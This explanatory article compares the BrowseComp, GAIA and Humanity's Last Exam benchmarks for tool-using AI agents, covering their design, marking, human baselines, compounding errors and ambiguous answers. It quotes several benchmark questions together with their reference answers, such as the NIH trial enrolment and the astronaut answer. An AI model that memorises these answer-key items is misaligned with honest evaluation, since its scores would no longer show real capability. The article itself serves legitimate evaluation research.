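# What BrowseComp, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam measure, and how they differ as tests of tool-using AI agents

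## What the three benchmarks are and the terms needed to compare them

BrowseComp, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are three AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, so that researchers can compare systems on the same test. All three consist of questions with short answers, and the headline result is the percentage of questions a system got right. BrowseComp questions concern facts that are hard to find on the live web. GAIA questions are everyday research chores that take several steps and often several tools. Academic specialists wrote the HLE questions, intending them for a system that answers from its own knowledge and reasoning without looking anything up.

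Companies and research groups often report scores on BrowseComp, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) side by side when they announce a new model. The *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), for instance, evaluates a web-research system on all three. The tasks are very different, so the same percentage means something different on each benchmark. A score of 60% on GAIA is far below the 92% that people without special training reached. On HLE, 60% is probably more than any single person could manage, because the questions cover over a hundred subjects. On BrowseComp, 60% would mean finding about 760 facts, each of which another person had failed to find within ten minutes when the question was new.

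### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. On its own, it can use only what it learned in training and the prompt. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then outputs either another request or a final answer.

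*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example. The question is which city ended up with the Vietnamese specimens discussed in a 2010 paper by the zoologist Nedoshivina. OpenAI's GPT-4 without tools replied that it could not browse the internet and gave no answer. GPT-4 with web browsing searched Bing once, found the title of a catalogue of moths, and correctly answered Saint Petersburg.

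GPT-4's failed attempt was closed-book, meaning the model worked without search, files or code execution. The term is easy to confuse with closed-ended, which HLE uses to describe its questions. A closed-ended question has one definite answer, whether or not the person or model answering it can look things up. Developers now run HLE both with and without tools, so a score means little unless the reader knows whether the system could search.

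The software around the model is the harness. It supplies the tools, the prompts, the memory and the limits, for example on how many searches the agent may make. Its influence can be large. The project behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran GAIA's public questions through two harnesses, a general-purpose one of its own and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. On the project's *GAIA Benchmark* page, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning effort scores 64% in one harness and 36% in the other, with the same model and the same questions. (An "evaluation harness", in Anthropic's usage, is something else: the infrastructure that hands out the tasks, runs them and records the steps.)

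### Why the answers are short

A benchmark's answer key is its list of reference answers. One GAIA question asks how many people actually enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne patients, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The reference answer is 90. The grader compares only the agent's final answer with that number, regardless of how many pages the agent opened to find it.

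This format is popular because open-ended work takes a lot of effort to mark. A program can compare thousands of short answers with a key easily, and it gives the same results every time. Human graders are slow, and they become less able to judge the work as it gets harder. Mialon and colleagues ask who would grade a whole book by an AI, or a proof that few people in the world can follow. A language model can grade instead, but without a key it needs to be stronger than the system it grades, so it can't be used to test the strongest system. Multiple-choice questions are also easy to mark, but a system can pick the right option by luck or by faulty reasoning.

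Mialon and colleagues compare a good agent task to proof of work, in which a computer must carry out a long calculation whose result anyone can check quickly. An agent must likewise take a long series of correct actions, and a mistake at any step will usually make the answer wrong, but checking the answer takes only one comparison.

Making answers easy to mark has drawbacks. GAIA's marking ignores how a system reached its answer, since several routes can be right and Mialon and colleagues saw no simple way to grade them. They also concede that some of their questions sound unnatural, because a question needs a lot of detail to have only one possible answer. A real user would ask something vaguer and want to see the sources.

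The question-and-answer format also limits what work the tests can cover. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of things afterwards. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A question-and-answer test checks only the answer, so none of the three benchmarks involves changing anything in the world.

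### The three tests

GAIA, named for general AI assistants, is the oldest of the three benchmarks. Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and data) and AutoGPT (an early agent project) published it in November 2023. They objected to building each new test from tasks that are harder for humans, such as law and science exams, because models kept catching up. GPT-4 reportedly scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where the estimate for human experts was 89.8%. Many existing tests of tool use ran in closed environments with a fixed set of program interfaces, so a good score might show only that a system had learned those interfaces. The researchers instead wrote questions that are conceptually simple for people but take many careful steps to answer, using the real web or an attached file. Their human annotators scored 92%, and GPT-4 with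 plugins scored 15%.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. They and a consortium of contributors described it a year later in the journal *Nature*, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It too was a response to MMLU, which no longer separated leading models because they had passed 90% on it. The organisers sought harder questions, an approach that GAIA's makers had rejected. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed, and the organisers turned away questions that current models could already answer. Mathematics makes up 41% of the benchmark. A question from a very different field asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near the tail of hummingbirds.

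OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), it did so because models with fast browsing tools had already mastered SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test of basic facts. A BrowseComp question can take an agent through tens or even hundreds of websites. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) gives an example that asks for the title of a short-lived 1990s television series. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who spent more than three decades in law enforcement. Anyone with a candidate title can check it against these clues, but no obvious query leads to the title. OpenAI compares BrowseComp to programming competitions, which are useful even though they measure only part of what a programmer does.

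Two terms in the table describe how answers are marked. Quasi exact match means that a program compares two short answers after standardizing their format, so that "$89706.00" matches "89706.00". A model judge is a language model that checks whether a response agrees with the answer key, allowing for differences in wording that a simple program would mark wrong. Because the judge is given the key, it does not need to be able to solve the question.

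| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 466 | 2,500, plus a private set | 1,266 |
| Public and withheld parts | Answers public for 165, withheld for the rest | 2,500 public with answers; private set withheld | All public with answers |
| Type of question | Everyday tasks in several steps, some with a file attached | Specialist academic questions; 24% multiple-choice, about 14% with an image | Hard-to-find facts that fit a set of clues |
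| Tools intended | Web browser, code, readers for files, images and audio | None | Live web search and browsing |
| Marking | Quasi exact match | Model judge | Model judge |
| Who can answer | People without special training (92% correct) | Specialists, each in their own field | Patient searchers; the writers checked that another person could not do it in ten minutes |

HLE's private questions help detect whether developers have tuned a model to the public ones, on purpose or by accident. They probably have if the model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones. BrowseComp doesn't allow this check because all 1,266 of its questions and answers are available to anyone. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) started from that full set when they built *BrowseComp-Plus*, their own version of the test.

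### How many questions GAIA has

Published counts of GAIA's questions differ slightly. Mialon and colleagues count 466 questions: 146 at Level 1 (the easiest), 245 at Level 2 and 75 at Level 3. They describe a public set of 166 questions with answers and a withheld set of 300. The public set in use has 165 questions, and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) lists 53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3. If the total is still 466, the withheld set must have 301.

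The scores support this. The best result on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, which covers the withheld part, was 93.36% in June 2026. That matches 281 right answers out of 301, but no whole number of right answers out of 300. The withheld part therefore seems to include one question that the paper placed in the other part. Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* page gives the size of the whole collection as "more than 450", and the *GAIA Benchmark* page shortens this to 450, but both refer to the same 466 questions.

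Leaving questions out makes a bigger difference. The Yunque system's developers used all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, but only the 103 public GAIA questions that need no image or other attachment and the 2,158 HLE questions without images. They also had a language model mark the GAIA answers instead of using the original rule, quasi exact match. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* uses string matching first to mark GAIA answers, with a language model as a fallback. A "GAIA score" may therefore be based on 301, 165 or 103 questions, under at least three marking rules.

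A small lead means less on a smaller set of questions, because each answer counts for more of the score. One extra right answer adds almost one percentage point on a set of 103 questions, nearly four points on the 26 public questions of Level 3, and less than a tenth of a point on BrowseComp.

### Attempts and ceilings

An agent can answer the same question differently from run to run, so its score depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Pass@1 is the share of questions that a system answers correctly with one attempt each. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on an agent built for GAIA, also defines pass@N, the probability that at least one of N independent attempts is right. If an agent has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, its pass@1 is 50%. Its pass@4 is the chance that it doesn't fail four times in a row, 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The agent is equally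 capable under both measures, and a user who doesn't know the answer has no sure way to tell which of the four attempts to believe.

Reporting the best of several complete runs is a milder form of the same thing. Mialon and colleagues averaged three runs in their paper where they could, but they report only the best run on the leaderboard.

The last term is saturation, which means that leading systems score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. MMLU was saturated by the time HLE appeared, and GAIA has since become saturated too. When Hugging Face announced a successor test in *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), it wrote that GAIA's easiest levels had become too easy and that its hardest questions were close to solved. Hugging Face has also closed the leaderboard for GAIA's public questions, which it considered no longer informative. In June 2026, the best system missed about 20 of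 the withheld questions, and a system two percentage points behind would have missed only six more.

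## GAIA: questions that are easy for people and take many steps

Paid annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, wrote most GAIA questions. Mialon and colleagues wrote a first set and gave it to the annotators as examples. An annotator started from one or more "sources of truth", which were pages or documents likely to stay available, such as a Wikipedia article or a file attached to the question. The instructions recommended combining several sources for harder questions. The annotator then had to make sure that the answer did not appear in plain text on the internet, so that a single search would not find it.

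The answer also had to be short, have only one correct form and stay the same over time. One question shows a photo of a pint of ice cream and asks how many percent its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. The question specifies the year because a later edit to the article could change the right answer. Partway through, the researchers began requiring annotators to check that an AI assistant was allowed to open the page with the evidence under the website's robots.txt, the file that lists pages automated programs should stay away from.

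Finally, annotators answered their own questions and recorded the steps they took, the tools they used and the time they needed.

### One question, step by step

Mialon and colleagues print such a record for the question about the acne trial on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its full wording also names the bacterium *H. pylori* and the months January to May 2018. The annotator took eight steps:

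1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Open the NIH website from the top result.
3. Search the site for "h pylori acne".
4. Click "More" and select "Clinical Trials".
5. Open the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that the trial's dates match the question.
7. Open the "Tabular View" of the trial's record.
8. Scroll down to "Actual Enrollment" and write down the number, which is 90.

This took eight minutes and one tool, a web browser. None of the steps requires medical knowledge, but an agent can make a mistake at most of them, such as opening the wrong trial or copying the wrong number.

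The hardest questions are similar but have more steps that can go wrong. One starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller. The agent has to identify the smaller one, find out which NASA astronaut group that person belonged to, and look up how long each member of the group had spent in space as of August 2023. Excluding anyone who never flew, it must then give the surname of the member with the least time in space and that time in minutes. The reference answer is "White; 5876". If the agent misidentifies the astronaut, it will probably search the wrong group and get the wrong answer, even if it does every later step correctly.

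### Validation and the human score

Two new annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 newly written questions, both agreed with the writer on 55%, only one agreed on 27%, and neither agreed on 18%. A question still counted as valid if one annotator agreed with the writer and the other had made a mistake.

By this rule, 68% of the questions were valid as written. The share was 75% at Level 1, 68% at Level 2 and 47% at Level 3, probably because each additional source can introduce ambiguity. The researchers repaired the faulty questions where they could, often with small changes, and removed the rest. They estimate that writing, checking and repairing a question took two hours of annotator time.

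The human score of 92% comes from the same validation answers, counting only those on valid questions. At least one of the two annotators had answered each valid question correctly, so the score could not have fallen below 50%. Over all 623 drafts, the annotators' answers matched the writer's a little more than two thirds of the time. Many of the mismatches came from flawed questions, so 92% is the fairer figure, though it covers only questions that someone other than the writer had shown to be answerable.

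All of these people lived in the United States and nearly all had a university degree (61% listed a bachelor's, 26% a master's and 17% a doctorate), so they were not a random sample of the public. They needed no training in a question's subject, but they were used to careful desk work.

### Levels and capabilities

GAIA's three levels depend on how many steps and tools the annotators needed to answer a question. Level 1 questions generally take at most five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools, and Mialon and colleagues describe them as suited to "a near perfect general assistant". These limits are approximate. The clinical-trial question is at Level 1 despite its eight recorded steps, and a question with fewer than ten steps can be at Level 3 if the websites are hard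 to navigate.

The researchers also used the annotators' lists of tools to work out which capabilities the questions require. Of the 466 questions, 355 need web browsing, 154 need coding, 138 need images, audio or video, and 129 need reading various file types. Many questions need more than one of these, and 32 need no tools. The coding count includes any question for which an annotator used a calculator. GAIA is therefore mainly a test of finding information on the web, often combined with doing a calculation or reading a document.

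The counts describe how people solved the questions. An agent may solve them with different tools, or with none if the model already knows a fact that the annotator had to look up.

### The first results, in 2023

The table gives the scores that Mialon and colleagues published with the benchmark, along with the average time that people needed.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
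| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| Average time for people | 6.8 min | 10.5 min | 17.7 min |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo without tools | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Search engine | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT read links, search the web or do calculations. Users had to select them by hand, so the researchers chose the ones that seemed most useful for each question. They call the score an "oracle" estimate because a person had already done part of the planning. The plugins also kept changing or disappearing from the store, so nobody could repeat the test exactly.

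For the search-engine baseline, a person typed each question into a search engine and checked whether the answer could be worked out from the first page of results. This worked for about 11 of the 146 questions at Level 1 and for none at the other levels. The annotators had evidently followed the rule that answers should not appear in plain text online, except for a few of the easiest questions.

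Access to tools did not guarantee a better score on GAIA. AutoGPT, which chose its own tools, answered only one Level 2 question correctly, fewer than GPT-4 did without tools. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT prompted the model caused the low score, but they did not test this.

Most questions seem to require the web, but GPT-4 without tools still scored above zero, mainly because it had memorized many of the facts needed along the way. The question writers had kept the final answers off the web, but the facts that lead to them are often on well-known pages that a model is likely to have seen in training. A model that remembers those facts only has to combine them. Some questions that came with a file or an image could also be solved without opening it.

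Many of the Level 1 questions that need no tools are puzzles, and GPT-4 did poorly on them. In one, a Rubik's cube has been taken apart, and the clues determine which piece is missing. GPT-4 reasoned at length and answered red and yellow, but the missing piece is green and white.

### How errors compound

A series of easy steps can be hard because each step adds another chance of a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the answer, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% reliability per step, it completes 8 steps about 66% of the time (0.95⁸) and 20 steps about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To match the human score of 87% at Level 3 on a 20-step task, it would need to get each step right about 99.3% of the time.

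*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task that an agent can complete at a given success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At a success rate of 50%, an agent that is 95% reliable on each step can complete between 13 and 14 steps, and one that is 99% reliable can complete about 69. A small improvement on a test of single steps can therefore make a large difference on a test like GAIA.

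This suggests that GAIA measures how reliably an agent carries out many ordinary steps in a row, more than whether it can do any one of them. The first results are consistent with this, since GPT-4 with plugins dropped from 30% at Level 1 to 0% at Level 3, while people, who rarely get a single step wrong, dropped only about seven points.

The 2023 scores could also reflect a lack of tools, since Level 3 questions need more kinds of tools as well as more steps. For each question, the researchers could give GPT-4 either its code and file-reading mode or up to three plugins, so it may have lacked the tools to answer some questions, however reliably it worked.

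### Recovery and dependence between steps

Sinha and colleagues trace their formula to a 2023 argument by Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the GAIA paper. The formula relies on two assumptions that are not quite true of real agents. It assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step and independent of what happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

Agents could already recover from a bad step in 2023. One GAIA question asks for the colour of the object under which James Bond hides with Pussy Galore at the end of *Goldfinger*. GPT-4 with browsing first searched for the colour of the "object", read a page about the ending, then searched for the colour of the parachute and correctly answered orange and white. Under the simple formula, the failed first search would have ended the attempt.

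Agents now routinely recover from failed steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined samples of agent runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a company's study of its own agent, the agent replanned on about 38% of GAIA tasks, mostly because a source had failed.

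However, agents still miss many errors that they could catch. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on questions from GAIA and a similar test, AssistantBench. The error that led to the failure typically appeared about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The results show that one early error, carried forward, can matter more than the number of steps that follow. Because the study covered only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents notice a mistake and go on to succeed.

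The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently is wrong in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later ones, which would make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. Models that reason at length before answering were mostly unaffected.

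Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent is perfectly reliable on half of all tasks and 90% reliable per step on the other half. Its average per-step reliability is 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks, while an agent that is 95% reliable per step on every task would complete 36%. The first agent completes more because its errors are concentrated in the tasks it is bad at. A benchmark with questions as varied as GAIA's will show some of this effect.

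Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) report a case with almost the same numbers in *APIFlow-Bench*. Their benchmark has office-style jobs that an agent carries out through software interfaces. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the individual subtasks. If success on each subtask were independent, it would pass about 35% of chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of the chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, because a model that copes with the early parts of a job usually copes with the later parts too.

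Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent's risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk stays roughly constant for each minute the work would take a person, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data seemed to show the risk falling. Zhao (2026) replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a plot of success against task length can't settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and under Zhao's assumptions some of them point to a rising risk.

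The formula therefore helps explain why small gains in reliability matter, but it can't predict a GAIA score. It is also unclear what should count as a step. The annotator took eight steps to find the trial's enrolment, while an agent that searched directly for the trial might need three.

### The milestone claim

Mialon and colleagues wrote that solving GAIA would be a milestone in AI research. They argued that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on whether a system can be as robust as an average person on questions like these. They related GAIA to "t-AGI", a proposed scale on which a system qualifies if it beats most human experts, given time *t*, at most tasks. People took about 7 to 18 minutes per GAIA question on average, so a system that solved GAIA would be near the short end of that scale.

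The comparison with people is limited because GAIA's human scores come from annotators, not experts, and the questions cover one family of tasks. The claim about robustness is also weaker than it may sound, because it treats success on such questions as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers claim only that a system able to solve GAIA would be an excellent assistant.

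Agents have since reached the human scores. The leading entry on Hugging Face's leaderboard in June 2026 scored 97.9%, 91.8% and 87.8% on the three levels, clearly beating the annotators at Level 1 and matching them at Levels 2 and 3. But an average score is a poor measure of robustness. An agent that always solves the same half of the questions and an agent that solves every question half the time would both score 50%, but a user could learn to rely only on the first. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA and a customer-service benchmark and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

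### Limits that the researchers state

All GAIA questions are in English, and most rely on English web pages. Mialon and colleagues point out that 80% of the world's population does not speak English and that about half of the web is in other languages. They warn against treating GAIA as general proof that an assistant works.

GAIA gives no credit for the steps taken to reach an answer, though Mialon and colleagues suggest that people or models could grade them in future. The score also applies to the whole system, so it doesn't show which part caused a wrong answer. For example, an image-recognition tool might return the wrong label, and the model might reason correctly from that label to a wrong answer.

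The researchers expected the benchmark to decay as its answers leaked into training data or pages with the evidence disappeared. They proposed removing broken questions and adding new ones every year.

GAIA doesn't require agents to do anything on a website beyond clicking, such as uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting. Testing such actions on real websites would risk spamming them, so the researchers left this for future work. The follow-up benchmark, Gaia2, includes some of these actions on a simulated smartphone.

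## BrowseComp: facts that are hard to find and easy to check

A BrowseComp question describes something through several clues and gives no obvious place to start, whereas someone reading a GAIA question can usually see how to begin, for example by opening a website it names. OpenAI had people write the BrowseComp questions backward. They started from a fact they already knew and added conditions until only that fact met all of them, according to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on another benchmark that summarizes BrowseComp's design.

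### An invented example

Suppose a writer chooses the title of an obscure paper about limpets as the answer. The writer then asks for the title of a paper that fits five clues. The paper appeared in a biology journal between 2004 and 2012, its first author once rowed in a national championship, its second author later ran for a town council, its acknowledgments include thanks to a lighthouse keeper, and a storm interrupted the fieldwork.

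If 20,000 papers fit the first clue, reading all their acknowledgments at a minute each would take 333 hours. A searcher going through them in random order would need about half that time on average to find the right one. But anyone who already has the right title can check it against all five clues in ten minutes, at two minutes per clue.

A good searcher would look for a clue that leaves a short list of candidates instead of reading 20,000 acknowledgments. Old election reports might mention 30 biologists who ran for town councils, and ruling out most of them on one other clue would take about an hour. But the question doesn't show which clue leads to a short list. If the local newspaper never put its archive online, the council clue is useless, and the searcher may spend an afternoon finding that out.

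Real BrowseComp questions have a similar number of clues. When Chen and colleagues had a model split them into self-contained sub-questions, it produced about seven per question. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, adapted 80 BrowseComp questions to a fixed collection of documents and found that about 70% of the facts behind the clues were needed to single out the answer. The rest only confirmed it, but they still help with checking because a wrong candidate is less likely to fit every clue by chance.

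### The gap between finding and checking

In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with three openly available models. They counted each model's search calls when it had to find an answer and when it had to check one it was given. For BrowseComp, they used a random sample of 100 questions.

| Average tool calls | BrowseComp: find | BrowseComp: check | GAIA: find | GAIA: check |
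|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 needed about four times as many calls to find an answer as to check one. On GAIA it needed only 1.6 times as many, and K2 needed almost the same number for both. This is probably because checking a GAIA answer often means repeating most of the steps that led to it.

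Even the BrowseComp ratios are much smaller than in the invented example, where finding the paper by brute force takes 2,000 times as long as checking it. Agents don't go through every possibility, and they can settle on a wrong answer early. GLM-4.5 answered only 19% of the sampled questions correctly before the researchers pushed it to search longer, so the table probably understates how much work it takes to find the right answer.

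### How the writers kept easy questions out

The answers had to be short, indisputable and unlikely to change. To check that each question was hard, the writers tried up to five simple searches and made sure none revealed the answer. They also confirmed that the models of the day failed. InfoQ lists these as GPT-4o with and without browsing, OpenAI o1 (an early model trained to reason at length) and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added conditions to make the question harder.

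According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, BrowseComp's questions cover entertainment, science, sports, history and other fields because the writers followed their own interests. OpenAI set no quotas for topics, and a language model sorted the questions into topics afterwards. The mix may therefore differ from what people need to look up at work. In *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) call the questions "typically trivia-like" and point out that they are in English and rely mostly on text. There are exceptions, such as 42 questions that Chen and colleagues set aside because they depend on distances in Google Maps.

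### How people did

OpenAI also had human trainers try the questions without AI assistance. They attempted 1,255 and believed they had solved 29.2% of them, or about 367, within two hours each. Of those answers, 86.4% matched the answer key, or about 317, which is a quarter of all the questions attempted. In the other 50 or so cases, some trainers must have made mistakes, but others may have found a second valid answer or an error in the key.

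*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark built on recent facts, later tested a new group of people on BrowseComp questions. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30%, almost the same as in the earlier test.

These numbers mean something different from GAIA's human score of 92%. GAIA's annotators could nearly always do the task, so an agent that scores lower is less reliable than a careful person. On BrowseComp, people mostly run out of time or patience. A program that can open hundreds of pages without tiring has an advantage, and it can beat the human score while still getting many questions wrong.

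### Skills that the questions isolate

Most BrowseComp questions need no attached files and little calculation, so the score depends mainly on how well an agent searches, including how long it persists. Zeng and colleagues found that agents often stopped long before they had used up their permitted searches. When an agent answered, the researchers told it to keep looking and allowed it more tool calls. One extension more than doubled GLM-4.5's tool use and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%. Several extensions raised Qwen3-2507's accuracy from 8% to 18%. The benefit shrank with each extension, and too many lowered accuracy.

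Persistence helps only if the agent also changes its approach. *LiveBrowseComp* examined agents' search records on BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues' version of the test, and found that agents often only reworded a failed search. In the invented example, such an agent would try one phrase after another about lighthouse keepers and never turn to the council elections.

An agent must also combine partial clues from different pages, and the four models examined in the same records were weak at this too. After a search returned a document that supported the answer, they used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

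Knowing when to stop is difficult because a wrong candidate can fit most of the clues. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models check each candidate answer against one clue at a time and mark the clue as supported, contradicted or not found. The final answer was the candidate with the most supported clues. With this rule, GPT-5-mini answered 60.5% of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. When they counted "not found" as support, accuracy fell to 50.5%. An agent that stops at the first candidate with no contradicted clues will therefore often stop too early.

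### When a second answer fits

The main weakness of writing backward is that the writer knows one answer that fits the clues but not whether others fit too. In the invented example, if each of the last four clues is true of one paper in ten, independently of the others, about 20,000 × 0.1⁴ = 2 other papers would fit all five clues by chance. If each clue is true of only one paper in twenty, the expected number falls to 0.125, which still leaves about a 12% chance that at least one other paper fits.

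It is easy to check that a BrowseComp answer fits the clues, but checking that it is the only one that does can take as long as finding it. Ten minutes is enough to confirm that the limpet paper fits, but proving that no other paper does would require going through the other 19,999. An agent that finds a different paper that fits all the clues will be marked wrong.

Some of the best evidence on how often this happens comes from *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Chinese counterpart of the test. The researchers ran several strong AI systems on 404 questions that had already passed their difficulty checks, and annotators examined every answer that differed from the key. They rejected 115 of the questions (28%) as ambiguous because another answer met all the conditions. The question writers, who all had a master's degree or doctorate and extensive experience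 of web search, had designed each question to have one answer.

The rate in BrowseComp may be quite different, since other people wrote it under other rules. Chen and colleagues removed only 13 questions for ambiguous or multiple answers. In one of them, the key gave a single username for the author of a story on an internet forum, but the story credited three. But their annotators were looking for evidence that supported the key, so they would have noticed another valid answer only by accident. Zhao and colleagues later found 10 errors in 200 of the questions Chen and colleagues had kept. Some of the errors were questions with several fully supported answers.

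Machine-written questions have the same problem. *FORT-Searcher* (2026), a project that generates search questions for training agents, had three annotators inspect samples of its questions. Among those that agents had at first failed to solve, only 72% had a unique answer. After the project revised them, 90% did. A question can look hard because agents find valid answers that differ from the one in the key.

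Researchers have tried several ways to catch questions with more than one correct answer. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six models answer each question three times and discarded the question if more than 80% of the 18 responses gave the same answer that had been marked wrong. This method misses an alternative answer that only one model finds. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used one AI agent to look for other possible answers and another to check the evidence for and against each, then had people review the results. They narrowed 17 of their 80 adapted questions.

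Aji and colleagues instead add "fingerprints", details that settle whether a candidate answer is right but are useless as search terms. Their example is a book with exactly 13 illustrations of cats. Anyone holding the book can count them, but no search engine indexes books that way. None of these methods can prove that an answer is unique, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully guarantee uniqueness for their own questions.

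### The first results, in 2025

In OpenAI's first results on the 1,266 questions, GPT-4o answered 0.6% correctly on its own and 1.9% with browsing. Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for searching the web over many steps, scored 51.5%, according to Sam Bent's blog post *BrowseComp*. Deep Research beat the human trainers from the start, whereas GAIA's first systems scored far below people.

Adding browsing alone helped GPT-4o answer only about 16 more questions correctly. Opening web pages evidently did little for a model that did not plan a long search, change direction and keep track of what it had ruled out. Deep Research did much better, but it had both a different underlying model and a different way of searching, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

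The low scores are also partly due to the filters. The writers kept only questions that GPT-4o failed with and without browsing, so it would have scored zero if it had always given the same answers. The filter removed the questions where browsing helped GPT-4o most, so browsing could have added more than 16 correct answers on an unfiltered set. The writers also removed questions that an early version of Deep Research could answer, which makes the finished agent's 51.5% more striking.

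Newer models can answer many more of the questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* tested several models on BrowseComp without tools, giving them four attempts at each question. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once. On the 80 questions that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues adapted, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.5% without tools and 85.0% with search. Some of this knowledge may come from leaked answers, but a model can also have learned the facts behind the clues.

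Such knowledge is especially valuable because the answers are much harder to find than to check. A model that can guess the limpet paper from memory skips the 333 hours of searching and needs only ten minutes to check its guess. In the search records from BrowseComp-Plus, more than half of the agents' queries were based on ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. For a recent model, a BrowseComp score therefore reflects both how well it searches and how often it can guess what to search for.

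### The same method on the Chinese web

Zhou and colleagues wrote BrowseComp-ZH from scratch in Chinese because translating the English questions would have changed their difficulty. Sites such as IMDb have no close equivalent on the Chinese web, and a translated clue may turn into a keyword that leads straight to the answer. Ten contributors chose facts in 11 fields, from film to medicine, then wrote questions with those facts as answers. They tried three combinations of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised a question if the answer appeared on the first page of results for any search.

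This produced 480 questions. Other annotators then had ten minutes to solve each one using only search engines, which eliminated 76 as too easy. Removing 115 ambiguous questions left the final 289.

On BrowseComp-ZH, GPT-4o scored 6.2% without browsing, and Deep Research scored 42.9%, the best result among more than 20 systems. The method thus produced a gap in Chinese similar to the one on BrowseComp. Without browsing, o1 scored 29.1%. GPT-4o's score was about ten times its score on BrowseComp, but this doesn't mean that it knew more about China, because Zhou and colleagues didn't exclude every question it could answer from memory. They revised a question only if both GPT-4o and DeepSeek could consistently find the answer with little effort while searching the web.

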